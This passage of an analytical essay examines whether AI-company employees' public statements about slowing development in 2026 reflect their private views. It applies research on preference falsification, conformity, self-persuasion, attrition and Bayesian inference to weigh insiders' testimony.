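By September, Anthropic and OpenAI employees who called for slower development were repeating an opinion their employers had endorsed on 28 July. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on 12 September Amodei published his essay. Employees who privately wanted to go faster now had a reason to keep quiet. Kuran's theory predicts that some staff would falsify their preferences in this new direction, praising a slowdown they do not want.

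The anonymous statements fit this explanation fairly well. Named employees warned about extinction and asked the whole industry to slow down, which their executives were also doing. Those who told Mills they feared executives would put profit first did so anonymously. If staff had simply lost their fear of speaking, more of them should have voiced that distrust openly. Confidentiality may explain some of the anonymity, because the sources also described unreleased models, but an employee can say she distrusts her chief executive's motives without revealing secrets.

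The order of events fits conformity less well. Most of the July signatories signed before the companies publicly endorsed the letter. The letter had more than 1,100 names on the first day and 1,224 on the next, according to thezvi. If many staff had signed to conform, they would probably have done so after the endorsement. However, staff at OpenAI may have known earlier that their employer would approve, and the organisers may already have reached most of the people likely to sign. Meta declined to comment on the letter, so its staff who signed could not have been following a company line.

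Some staff also asked for more than their executives did. According to six people, AI workers urged senior executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place, while Amodei did not want to halt training. Without any executive's approval, Coxon said publicly that neither company was acting responsibly, and his colleagues welcomed the statement in their chat. Executives also faced pressure in the opposite direction. Axios reported in August, citing The Information, that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings.

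Staff may also have influenced executives. Executives who depend on a few hundred researchers have good reason to adopt an opinion that those researchers already hold. When Altman promised his staff that he would be willing to slow down, many of them were organising to demand it. If staff persuaded the executives, their agreement is not a sign that staff were conforming.

The three explanations probably apply to different people and different opinions. Fear of extinction was common among safety staff well before July, and many had expressed it. The incidents and the newest models seem to have spread it to people such as Coxon and made it more urgent for the rest. Executive approval made it less risky to ask for a slowdown by name. The record offers least support for the claim that a workforce that had publicly praised the race had opposed it all along and finally admitted it, because no report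 pairs an employee's earlier praise with a doubt she recorded privately at the time.

### The records that would settle it

The most useful missing record is the earlier history of the group chats. Somebody with access could draw a random sample of messages about strategy from March, June and September, remove the names, and have readers who don't know the dates classify each one. The sample should follow the same people throughout, because a chat that 20 worried employees created in August would show more alarm than an older one even if nobody had changed their mind.

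The letter's organisers could reveal when they wrote the first draft, when they invited each group of staff, and how many people refused. The published list does not distinguish people who signed on 15 July from those who signed on 27 July, but only the later signers could have known about OpenAI's disclosure. AIWI might have measured any change directly if its survey of laboratory staff had used the same questions in spring and autumn.

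The best test of the third explanation would be an anonymous survey, taken after the executives' endorsements, that asked whether staff wanted development to be slower, faster or about the same. A survey that asked only about a slowdown would miss employees who wanted faster development and now had a reason to hide it.

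## Whether long falsification changes the private view

If the engineer who doubts her company's plan keeps defending it on panels every month for three years, her private view may have moved towards her public one by the time anyone holds a secret ballot. Such a shift after long falsification is called erosion.

If long falsification erodes private doubts, anonymous surveys become harder to interpret. Suppose 40 of 100 staff doubted a plan in 2023 but praised it anyway, and by 2026 half of them have come to believe what they were saying. An untraceable ballot in 2026 would accurately count 20 doubters and 80 supporters. But 20 of those supporters would hold their opinion because of past pressure, not because they learned anything about the plan, and anonymity could not reveal doubts they no longer have.

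### Three ways that praise could become belief

Kuran argues that falsification mostly changes the minds of people who arrive later. People who praise a plan they doubt also keep quiet about the facts and arguments behind their doubts, so newcomers never hear those arguments or facts. His 1995 book describes how "unthinkable" ideas, which people dare not express, become "unthought" ideas, which no longer occur to anyone. His examples are whole societies, where an older generation dislikes an institution but says nothing, and a younger one keeps it because nobody explained what was wrong with it. At a fast-growing AI company, a generation of staff might last two or three years.

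Kuran expects falsification to change private views most where people learn about an issue from others instead of from experience, where no open dissenters remain, and where outside ideas cannot get in. AI companies meet only the first condition. An engineer can see whether a model passes a test, but she has no experience of whether a six-month lead prevents a catastrophe. The other two conditions fit badly because newcomers can find the case against racing in the news. The effect is more plausible for objections that depend on confidential knowledge. If the only people who know that a safety test was weak all say it was strong, no outsider can supply the missing argument.

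A second possibility is that people's private views drift towards what they wrongly believe their colleagues think. Suppose every engineer on a team privately rates her confidence in the plan at 4 out of 10 but says 7 in meetings. Each believes the others, and each year her private rating moves a fifth of the remaining distance to 7. The team's private average rises to 4.6 after one year and about 5.5 after three, although the engineers have learned nothing new about the plan and none of them privately rated it 7 at the start.

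People may also persuade themselves by arguing. To defend the plan on a panel, the engineer has to look for good reasons for it. She finds several, rehearses them and remembers them, but spends no time on the objections. After enough panels, the arguments in favour come to mind most easily.

### Dissent that survives obedience

The political scientist James Scott thought people could obey for generations without being convinced. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he drew on the history of slaves, serfs and peasants who deferred to their masters in public and mocked them in private. He called the private talk a "hidden transcript", and thought observers mistook obedience for consent because they saw only the public behavior.

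Scott argues that dissent survives because people can share it with others in the same position, away from the powerful. AI company staff have places to do this, including the encrypted chats and private dinners of autumn 2026. An engineer who confides her doubts to friends every month rehearses the objections as well as the defence, so her private view should change less than that of an engineer who tells nobody. Scott also described the excitement when somebody first says the hidden transcript aloud to the powerful, and Anthropic staff greeted Jacob Coxon's resignation post in a similar way.

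But Scott allowed that subordinates might come to accept their position if many of them had a good chance of eventually holding power themselves, or if their superiors isolated them and watched them closely. The first exception fits AI companies well. A junior engineer may lead a team within a few years and may own shares, and unlike a serf, she applied for the job. Scott's evidence, such as songs and jokes, also overrepresents the dissent that survived, because people who came to believe in their masters left no hidden transcript.

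### Students who moved towards a drinking norm

The best-known evidence that private attitudes can drift towards a misjudged norm comes from Princeton University. In *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*, Prentice and Miller (1993) asked 50 second-year students twice in one term how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. The students overestimated their peers' comfort. Over the term, the men's own attitudes moved towards this mistaken estimate, but the women's did not.

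The study had only about 25 students of each sex, so the difference between men and women could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that people do not automatically drift towards what they think is normal, because the women also misjudged their peers but kept their own opinion.

Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, later tested whether teaching students that people overestimate how comfortable their peers are with drinking would change how much they drank. They randomly assigned new Princeton students to discuss either this mistake or how to make responsible decisions for themselves, and 452 students attended. Four to six months later, those who had discussed the mistake reported drinking significantly less than the others. Schroeder and Prentice think the discussion weakened the norm's influence on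 them. However, the students reported their own drinking, and those who had heard that their peers were uneasy about it may have been more inclined to understate it.

Like new employees, these students had joined a close-knit institution and wanted to fit in. But the comparison is limited because comfort with drinking is largely a matter of taste, whereas the engineer's doubt is a belief that test results and events can confirm or refute. The students also weren't necessarily falsifying their views. The Princeton results are evidence that private attitudes can shift toward a misjudged norm, but not that praising the norm increases the shift.

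If the same thing happens at AI companies, staff would drift towards whichever attitude they overestimate in their colleagues, which could be faith in the plan at one company and alarm at another. A company that wanted to prevent this could share the results of an anonymous staff survey with its employees.

### East Germans after reunification

East Germans lived for decades under an official view that was risky to contradict. *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) compared them with West Germans after reunification in 1990. It used a long-running household survey that asked in 1997 and 2002 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. The sample included about 7,000 yearly responses from East Germans and 11,400 from West Germans.

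In 1997, East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than similar West Germans to say that this was mainly or only the state's job, according to the 2006 version of the paper. The gap was wider among people who had lived longer under communism. It was 3 to 11 points among those born after 1975, depending on the question, and 21 to 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. The East German government had fallen seven years before the first of these surveys, so respondents had little reason to flatter it, and many had apparently come to hold part of its official view.

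This counts against the strongest reading of Scott, in which private opinion survives any amount of public obedience. It is much weaker evidence that falsification itself changes minds. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln suggest that schools and state media taught people to favour a strong state, or that people got used to one. Either could have happened to someone who never falsified their views. About a quarter of the gap disappears when they allow for the public money that flowed to the poorer eastern states. Other economists have argued that the two regions already differed before Germany's division.

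East Germans also rejected the government in 1989, but afterward many still shared its view of what a state should provide. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company might lose all trust in her executives and still assume, after years of hearing it, that somebody will build the technology anyway.

A few years at an employer influence people much less than a lifetime under a government that controls schools and newspapers. A better comparison may be with East Germans after 1990, when they began living under a new system. The gap between East and West Germans narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points between 1997 and 2002, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute about two thirds of this, or roughly 2 to 5 points, to the same people changing their minds. If private views at an AI company changed at that pace, most staff surveys would be too small to detect it.

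Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023) added a 2017 survey in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* and found, on average, no further significant change within individuals after 2002. The gap kept narrowing mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

### Arguing for a side

Two sets of experiments are closer to the case of the engineer preparing for her panel. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign each debater a side. Debaters became more confident in their assigned side and adjusted their beliefs about relevant facts to suit it. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side, and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. In 2024, Vaidis and colleagues published a test of "induced compliance" that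 39 psychology laboratories had run with 4,898 participants. Participants who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position, compared with those who wrote about something neutral. Stressing that participants were free to refuse made no significant difference.

The debaters' task was much like the engineer's, but their circumstances were different. Their careers didn't depend on the motions, and they argued each one for hours rather than years. Neither study can establish whether small effects accumulate over many panels or wear off after each one.

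The finding about freedom to refuse matters because of dissonance theory, the psychologist Leon Festinger's proposal that people feel uncomfortable when their actions contradict their beliefs, and often relieve the discomfort by changing the belief. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) paid students to tell the next participant that a very dull task had been enjoyable. Students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than students who got $20. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while the students who got $1 lacked such a reason and resolved the conflict by deciding that the task hadn't been so bad.

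Like the student paid $20, an engineer who tells herself that she praises the plan because her job depends on it can explain her words without needing to believe them. So the private views of deliberate falsifiers, whom Leahy and Alfour accuse of lying, should change least. Views should change most among staff who have mild doubts, think they are speaking freely, and don't notice how much they want their colleagues' approval. If this is right, the most cynical staff at an AI company would give the most informative answers in an untraceable ballot.

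The newer experiments make this prediction doubtful. Debaters know that the organisers chose their side at random, which is as good an excuse as any salary, and they persuaded themselves anyway. In the 2024 test, participants with little choice changed about as much as those with more. Perhaps people change because they have been thinking up arguments, and knowing why they are doing it gives them little protection. The two theories differ about which employees are most at risk:

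| Employee who doubts the plan | Dissonance theory | Self-persuasion by arguing |
|---|---|---|
| Knows she speaks for pay and writes her own talk | Little change | Change |
| Knows she speaks for pay and reads out a prepared statement | Little change | Little change |
| Thinks she speaks freely and writes her own talk | Change | Change |
| Thinks she acts freely but only signs a statement | Change | Little change |

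The first row is the most useful for telling them apart. It describes a spokesperson or policy researcher who writes persuasive material for a plan she knows she doubts.

### Feigned agreement at work

Patricia Hewlin, who studies organisations, uses the term "facades of conformity" for what employees create when they suppress their own values and pretend to share their employer's. This is close to preference falsification in an ordinary workplace. In *Wearing the cloak* (2009), she surveyed 238 employees in several industries. Employees reported pretending more when they felt excluded from decisions or belonged to a minority. Those who pretended more were also more emotionally exhausted, and the more exhausted employees were more likely to want to leave.

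Hewlin, Kim and Song (2016) found a similar pattern in two more surveys, of 404 and 622 people. They treat pretending as a way for people who fear for their jobs to protect themselves, but those who pretended felt less attached to their employer and were more inclined to leave. *The effects of facades of conformity on employee voice and job satisfaction* (2019), based on 401 pairs of employers and employees at a large manufacturer, links pretending to exhaustion, and through exhaustion to lower job satisfaction and less willingness to speak up. An engineer who praises a plan she doubts might therefore become less likely to object in the small meetings where her objection would matter.

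*Limiting facades of conformity and its impact*, based on 155 doctoral students and 286 working adults, found less pretending among people who felt that their organisation supported them and who got on well with their supervisor. But Burnett, Dumas and Hewlin argue in *To thine own self be true?* that people whose values differ from their employer's pretend more when their leader is principled. In their laboratory experiment, undergraduates who seemed to disagree with their discussion group put up more of a front if they thought its leader had integrity. This is a reason to look for feigned agreement at companies whose staff admire the founders, as well as those where staff fear them.

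Hewlin's findings do not rule out erosion, even though people whose pretending reliably turned into belief should become more attached to their employer and less strained. The surveys can only find people who are still pretending. Suppose 100 employees start to feign agreement and 60 of them sincerely believe within a year. A researcher who arrives then will count 40 who are feigning, many of them exhausted, and will not see that the other 60 ever pretended. It is also unclear which causes which, because exhausted people may come to dislike their employer and hide it.

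Hewlin's participants resemble AI company staff more closely than students or East Germans do, since they were mostly adults describing their own jobs. But they described a general mismatch of values, and an employee can share all of a company's values and still think its strategy will fail. Hewlin's findings are most relevant to who leaves.

### How doubters can disappear without changing their minds

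If people who feign agreement leave sooner than sincere supporters, attrition will make a workforce more supportive even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 staff doubt its plan. Each year 25 per cent of the doubters and 10 per cent of the supporters leave, and the company replaces everyone who goes. One in five of the replacements doubts the plan.

In the first year 10 doubters and 6 believers leave. The 16 replacements include about 3 doubters, so the total falls from 40 to about 33. The same calculation gives the later years:

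| Year | Doubters at the start | Doubters who leave | Doubters who join | Doubters at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 33.2 |
| 2 | 33.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 27.9 |
| 3 | 27.9 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 23.8 |

After two years there are about 28 doubters. If the rates stayed the same for long enough, the number would settle at about 9.

Anonymous surveys of this company at the start and two years later would show doubt falling from 40 to 28 per cent, even though staff have not talked themselves into the plan and the plan has not proved itself. An outsider who saw only the survey results might wrongly conclude that one of these had happened.

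Growth can have the same effect even if nobody leaves, and AI companies have grown fast enough for this to matter. Suppose the company instead hires another 100 people, one in five of whom has doubts. It then has 60 doubters among 200 staff, so their share has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent.

Hewlin's results make the higher departure rate among doubters plausible, but Hewlin measured the intention to leave, and shares can keep people in a job they want to quit. Doubters might wait for their equity to vest and then leave at the same time, so their number would hold steady for years and then drop suddenly. The example also assumes that the doubters are the unhappy ones. At a company whose executives have begun to call for a slower pace, the people who want to go faster may be the first to leave.

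The German researchers met the same difficulty. About 3 million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, from a population that had peaked at 19.1 million. If those who disliked a powerful state were the most likely to leave, the people who stayed would have favoured a powerful state even if communism had changed nobody's opinion. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln reply that if migration alone explained the gap, each person's views should have stayed the same after 1990, but many people's views changed. The 7 per cent of East Germans in their sample who had moved west after reunification were much less in favour of state support than those who stayed in the east. The researchers could not tell whether these people had adapted to their new neighbours or had thought differently before they moved.

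### What former staff and burnout reports add

Former staff who speak out, such as William Saunders and Coxon, describe doubts that survived or grew, so working at a frontier company does not always erode doubt. Their accounts can't show how often it does, because people who come to believe in the plan have no reason to resign over it or talk to a reporter. In the example above, the public would hear from some of the 10 doubters who left in the first year, but not from the 30 who stayed.

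Coxon's description of colleagues who feared the race but had accepted it is more suggestive. If it is accurate, they still feared AI but may have stopped believing that anyone could stop the race. That would be a partial erosion of their private view, and a comfortable one, since people who think the race can't be stopped need not feel bad about carrying on. But they may equally have thought this when they joined.

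The best witness would be someone who doubted a plan, defended it, came to believe in it, and later realised what had happened, but even she would need dated notes to confirm her earlier doubts. Bem and McConnell (1970) had students write essays against their own opinions and then asked them what they had thought beforehand. The students tended to recall an earlier opinion close to their new one. An employee whose doubts have faded may therefore sincerely report that she never had any.

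Reports of burnout are also hard to interpret. The Financial Times described staff who sought counselling or took time off because, they said, they feared what they were building. Their fear of AI had evidently not faded, but an engineer who says openly that AI might kill everyone can lose sleep over it too, and long hours exhaust people whatever they believe. To connect burnout with falsification, a researcher would have to show that burnout is more common among staff who publicly praise a plan they doubt than among equally worried staff who speak openly.

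If burnout does drive people out, a company could lose its most distressed doubters and then appear calmer in its next staff survey.

### Following the same people

A single anonymous survey cannot separate erosion from attrition, and neither can two surveys that question whoever happens to work at the company each time. The researcher has to follow individuals. In the attrition example, 84 of the original 100 staff remain after a year, and 30 of them were doubters at both dates. Compare a company where nobody leaves and 7 of the 40 doubters change their minds:

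| Cause | Doubters among all staff, first survey | Doubters among all staff, a year later | Doubters among those who answered both, first survey | Doubters among those who answered both, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | 40% | 33% | 36% | 36% |
| Changed minds | 40% | 33% | 40% | 33% |

The companies have the same figures for all staff and differ only in the last two columns. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln used this method to estimate how much of the narrowing of the German gap came from people changing their minds and how much came from turnover. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln used it again and showed that turnover later became the main cause.

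A survey can link a person's answers over time without identifying her by asking her to create the same code in each round, for instance from letters and numbers that only she would combine. But the more often she answers, the easier it is to identify her from her role, start date and changing opinions. A nervous engineer may therefore refuse a second round, and if nervous doubters drop out, researchers will mistake their absence for ordinary attrition. For this reason, researchers should also question people after they leave.

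Even then, a drop in doubt among people who stay might be ordinary persuasion, since the plan may have worked or new evidence may have come in. Erosion in the strict sense requires that falsification caused the change, so the researcher should also ask doubters whether they have publicly defended the plan since the last round. Suppose that after a year, 15 of 100 doubters who had kept quiet no longer doubt the plan, compared with 30 of 100 who had defended it. That difference of 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11, would be reasonable evidence that defending the plan had an effect. If 40 per cent of staff have doubts and a quarter of doubters leave each year, the researcher would need about 670 respondents at the start to have 200 doubters to compare a year later.

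The comparison would still be imperfect, because people with mild doubts find it easier to praise a plan and are probably also easier to persuade. Asking people at the start how strong their doubts are, and comparing those who start at the same level, would reduce this problem. A company could do better by choosing at random which willing speakers go on panels, as the debate organisers did when they assigned sides.

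Two further questions would help to identify the mechanism. The first would ask staff what they think their colleagues privately believe, so that the researcher could check whether their own private views move towards those estimates, especially the mistaken ones. The second would ask staff to list the best objections to the plan that they have heard, which would test Kuran's account directly. If he is right, newcomers in later years should list fewer objections that depend on inside knowledge than earlier newcomers did after the same time in the job.

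## How much to infer from what insiders say

Without a study comparing what laboratory staff say publicly and privately, an outsider who hears an engineer defend her employer on a panel has to estimate how much the remark reveals about her private view. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows which guesses that estimate depends on.

### What a reassurance and a warning are worth

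Suppose panel moderators ask 200 staff, who answer under their own names, whether their employer's plan is sound. Privately, half trust the plan and half doubt it. Most of the doubters reassure the audience. Some of those who trust the plan still warn the audience, perhaps because they want people to take the remaining danger seriously.

| Private view | Reassure | Warn |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who trust the plan | 95 | 5 |
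| 100 who doubt it | 70 | 30 |

The audience hears 165 reassurances, and 95 of them (58 per cent) come from people who trust the plan. It hears only 35 warnings, but 30 of them (86 per cent) come from doubters.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers more quickly. It is how much more probable a statement is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false, and Bayes' rule says:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

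A reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 95/70, or about 1.4, so it raises the probability that the speaker trusts the plan from 50 to 58 per cent. A warning has a ratio of 30/5, or 6, so it raises the probability that she doubts the plan from 50 to 86 per cent.

The inference also depends on how many supporters and doubters work at the company. In the earlier hiring example, few doubters applied, so the company ended up with 200 supporters and 30 doubters. At the same rates of warning, 10 supporters and 9 doubters would warn, so an outsider who heard a warning should think it slightly more likely than not that the speaker trusts the plan.

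Now suppose warnings win approval, and 20 of the 100 people who trust the plan give one. The audience then learns very little from either answer. The ratio for a warning falls from 6 to 1.5, so a warning raises the probability of doubt from 50 per cent to only 60. Reassurance also becomes less useful, because 80 people who trust the plan and 70 who doubt it now give it. It raises the probability of trust from 50 per cent to only 53.

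Angeli and Lowe, in *Virtue Signals*, found that academics who tweeted about racial justice were more likely to favour minority students in an experiment, so the tweets were somewhat informative. But in the aftermath of George Floyd's murder, when more people were tweeting about the subject, the tweets became almost completely uninformative. An earlier version of the study, *Do Virtue Signals Signal Virtue?*, adds that people were scrutinising silence more closely at the time, and that less visible acts such as retweets carried most of the information. By analogy, an extinction warning that an Anthropic employee posted in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned is weaker evidence of what the employee believes than the same warning in an internal memo from 2024.

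The ratio also depends on what the warning is about. Many staff who support their employer's plan think AI could kill everyone, and some support the plan for that reason. If 40 per cent of the plan's doubters and 32 per cent of its supporters would say publicly that AI could kill everyone, the ratio is 1.25, and the remark is almost useless as evidence about the plan. If 6 per cent of doubters and 0.5 per cent of supporters would say publicly that their employer should not release its latest model, the ratio is 12, and a reader who had thought the speaker equally likely to doubt or support the plan would raise the probability of doubt to 92 per cent.

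### Why an honest adviser might hide the truth

Kuran's engineer misstates her view to avoid disapproval. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) showed that an adviser may do the same even if she cares only about good decisions. His example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy. If she says so, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on everything else. So she may recommend a policy she thinks is bad so that the policymaker will trust her later advice.

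The model has two rounds, each with four steps:

1. The truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. The adviser gets a private hint that is usually right.
2. She tells the decision-maker 0 or 1. A good adviser wants what he wants. A biased one wants him to lean towards 1 whatever the truth is, and he doesn't know which kind she is.
3. He acts on the probability he now gives to 1.
4. The truth comes out, and he revises his opinion of her.

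In the second round, advisers no longer have a reason to protect their reputations. The good adviser reports her hint, the biased one always says 1, and the decision-maker gives a report of 1 more weight the more he trusts the adviser. A good adviser therefore wants him to trust her by the time the second round begins.

Suppose he starts at 50 per cent that she is good, hints are right 75 per cent of the time, good advisers are honest in the first round and biased ones always say 1. Morris's formulas then give:

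| She says | The truth | His belief that she is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% |
| 1 | 0 | 20% |

An honest adviser who says 1 and turns out to be right still loses some of her reputation, because biased advisers say 1 more often than she does. When she next reports a 1, the person she advises will think it 57 per cent likely to be true, rather than the 75 per cent he would have given if he trusted her completely. If the second decision matters much more than the first, she does better to say 0 now, whatever her hint. Morris proves that when the future matters enough, the first message carries no information. Honest advisers avoid saying 1, so anyone who says it looks biased and isn't believed. Biased advisers then have no reason to say it either.

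The engineer in the meeting of eight could face this problem. If her colleagues know that some people object to every release, objecting makes her look like one of them, even if the model later proves dangerous. She may approve a release that worries her slightly so that her colleagues will listen when one worries her a lot. At a company where staff suspect each other of always wanting to ship, she might instead keep quiet about evidence that a model is safe.

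Outsiders often suspect laboratory staff of being either alarmists or salespeople. Morris notes that when advisers could be biased in either direction and can choose among more than two messages, their messages cluster in the middle. An outsider who hears many staff put the chance of catastrophe at "about 10 per cent" can't tell whether they believe it or have picked a number that sounds neither hysterical nor complacent.

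Defying the approved opinion doesn't prove sincerity either. In *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2015) describe circumstances in which unbiased experts take an unpopular position to protect their reputations.

Morris's problem largely disappears if the adviser can prove what she saw, because then her reputation depends on telling the truth. A test result or a dated document is therefore stronger evidence than an opinion from the same person. Morris also points out that concern for reputation makes biased advisers give less biased advice and helps the decision-maker learn whom to trust. Anonymity removes the pressure to misreport, but it also removes these benefits.

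### What students said when others could see

Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, measured a gap of this kind among students at two Californian universities. In three waves between 2019 and 2023, 1,699 undergraduates rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 10. Some statements were about sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery and trigger warnings, and others about dull ones, such as abolishing the one-cent coin. Braghieri promised a random half of the students anonymity. He told the rest that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and in the last wave he also showed them their own names.

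On the sensitive subjects, the public answers were about 0.13 standard deviations closer than the private ones to what students considered acceptable on campus. That is roughly the distance from the 50th to the 55th percentile of the private answers. Among the statements used in all three waves, the largest shift was a third of a point out of ten. On the dull subjects, public and private answers hardly differed. The 2021 working paper had reported 0.24 standard deviations from the first wave alone, so the estimate fell by nearly half as the sample grew. The economists Fradkin and Benzell (2025) called the differences "surprisingly small" when they discussed the study on their podcast, in *When Humans and Machines Don't Say What They Think*.

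The loss of information was larger. Braghieri tested how well students' answers to the sensitive questions predicted whether they were Democrats. In random pairs of one Democrat and one non-Democrat, predictions based on private answers identified the Democrat 82 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for public answers and 50 per cent for guessing. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* that public statements were 30 to 50 per cent less informative than private ones on a broader measure.

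A small average shift can hide a lot about what people privately believe, because they don't all shift by the same amount. If every engineer publicly halved her estimate of the risk, outsiders could double it to recover her private one. If only some do, a public estimate of 5 per cent could come from someone who believes 5 or someone who believes 10. Braghieri calls this scrambling. In his experiment, Independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats, which made the campuses look more uniform than they were. At an AI company, the same pattern would hide whichever view is in the minority.

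A further 656 students tried to work out what their peers privately thought. Orlando reports that they tended to take public answers as authentic unless Braghieri drew their attention to social image. But students can also overcorrect. Braghieri found that they systematically overestimated how much social image had distorted the answers. An earlier group did not make this mistake after seeing two examples that compared public answers with the private average. Outsiders have no such examples for AI companies, so someone who has just learned about preference falsification may easily overestimate it.

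The gap between public and private views among laboratory staff could be larger or smaller than the one Braghieri found among students. It could be larger because staff on a panel may be risking their careers, while the students had little to lose except the good opinion of strangers. It could be smaller because a question about a company's plan has a factual answer, and an engineer who misstates it may later have to explain why she was wrong.

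### Comparing the witnesses

| Witness | Incentive | Selection | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff, named | Keep the approval of managers and colleagues | Confident people, and those whose view the company welcomes | Would her own colleagues have disliked hearing this? |
| Anonymous sources | Change a decision or hurt a rival at little personal risk | People with a complaint and a journalist's number | Did she see it herself, and can anyone check it? |
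| Leavers with equity at stake | Protect the value of their shares | People who could afford to go, or could no longer bear to stay | Does her statement help or hurt her own holding? |
| Leavers without equity at stake | Justify leaving, please a new audience | People who disagreed enough to go | Did she say or write this before she left? |
| Executives | Satisfy investors, recruits and governments | People who believed in the company enough to run it | What has the company given up because of this belief? |
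| Staff who say nothing | Avoid trouble, or save time | Nearly everyone | Would somebody in her position normally have spoken? |

When staff speak under their own names, outsiders should give most weight to statements their audience would not want to hear. At Anthropic in September 2026, a remark that the danger was exaggerated would have deserved more weight than a warning about extinction. Swante Scholz's complaint that Google was contributing to a dangerous race deserves more weight than a general warning about AI because it was about his own employer.

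Anonymous sources avoid most of this pressure. The economist Glenn Loury, in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, takes for granted that there is "more guileless expression in whispers than in print". But a source nobody can identify also faces no consequences for exaggerating, and journalists are more likely to hear from people who are upset. When eight people say that OpenAI cut its safety tests from months to days, others can in principle check that against schedules and records, but they have nothing comparable to check when a source says that executives have lost touch with the risks.

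An employee who gives up a fortune to speak after leaving provides unusually good evidence that she is sincere. Suppose 1 in 50 employees who doubt the company's plan would do this, but only 1 in 2,000 of those who trust it. Doubters are then 40 times as likely to do it, so if we had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that she doubted the plan, we should now put it at about 98 per cent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, comes close to this case. A former employee who criticises the company while keeping her shares is also credible, because her criticism could lower their value. Outsiders should give less weight to praise from someone who still holds shares.

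Even when leavers are honest, their views are a poor guide to those of the colleagues they left behind. In the attrition example, 40 per cent of the staff doubted the plan, but 10 of the 16 people who left in the first year were doubters. A survey of those leavers would have found that 63 per cent doubted the plan.

Executives' words are hard to interpret because they speak to so many audiences. A company gives up little by including a warning in a share offering, and a promise to slow down if rivals do requires little of it until those rivals agree. Decisions are better evidence. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company delayed training a recent model to improve security. If so, it gave up some time, but outsiders would need to know how much, and whether the delay had another cause.

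Silence is almost no evidence of what any one person thinks. Suppose 20 per cent of those who trust the plan praise it unprompted and the rest say nothing, while 5 per cent of doubters praise it, 5 per cent criticise it and 90 per cent say nothing. Doubters are then 90/80 times as likely to be silent, so a 50 per cent chance that an employee doubts the plan rises only to 53 per cent if she says nothing. Her silence is more informative if she used to give talks about the plan and has stopped, but she may have stopped because she changed jobs or had a baby.

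### A few warnings from thousands of staff

Only a handful of current employees followed Coxon by name, from companies with thousands of staff. Suppose ten people at a company of 2,000 criticise its plan without anyone asking, and that nobody who trusts the plan does so. The number of doubters then depends entirely on how willing they are to speak:

| Share of doubters who speak | Doubters at the company | Share of all staff |
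|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33 | 2% |
| 5% | 200 | 10% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 50% |

The same ten warnings could come from a nearly unanimous workforce or an evenly divided one. Critics of the companies tend to assume something like the bottom row and defenders something like the top, but the warnings don't favor either assumption. Outsiders would need to estimate the first column separately, for instance by comparing named and untraceable answers to the same question.

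### From what she believes to what is true

The calculations so far concern what a speaker believes. Most outsiders also want to know whether she is right, but her statements are usually much weaker evidence of that.

Suppose staff are only fairly good judges of a plan. If it is unsound, 60 per cent of them privately doubt it, and if it is sound, 40 per cent do. An outsider who somehow learned for certain that one engineer doubted it would have a ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and even odds that the plan is unsound would rise to 60 per cent. A public warning does slightly less, because it is imperfect evidence of her doubt. At the rates in the first example, the chance that she warns is

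- if the plan is unsound: 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20
- if the plan is sound: 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15

so the ratio is 1.33. The warning that moved the outsider from 50 to 86 per cent on what the engineer thinks moves him only from 50 to 57 per cent on whether the plan will fail.

This second step is much stronger for things that staff can see for themselves. If 90 per cent of testers would privately doubt a safety test that was too weak, and only 10 per cent would doubt an adequate one, the same warning raises the probability that the test is too weak from 50 to 79 per cent.

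Further warnings add up only if they are independent. If an outsider starts at even odds that the plan is unsound, warnings from ten engineers who each studied it separately would raise the probability to 95 per cent. If all ten got their doubts from the same incident and discussed it in the same group chat, their warnings may raise it to little more than 57 per cent, the figure for a single warning. Many of the warnings of 2026 had shared origins. Hubinger and Marks were endorsing a former colleague's post, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and almost everyone had read about the Hugging Face attack. These people could all be sincere, and their shared evidence could be good, but an outsider should count that evidence once. If two teams at different companies found the same fault in different models, the outsider should count both findings. The same applies to reassurances,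 for example if forty staff repeat an argument from one memo by their chief executive.

The outsider also has to ask how many people did not warn. If the ten independent warnings came from a panel of 50 engineers, and the other 40 reassured the audience, the probability that the plan is unsound falls from 95 to 61 per cent. Each reassurance is very weak evidence, but together they add up. Journalists rarely report how many people they approached, or what the others said.

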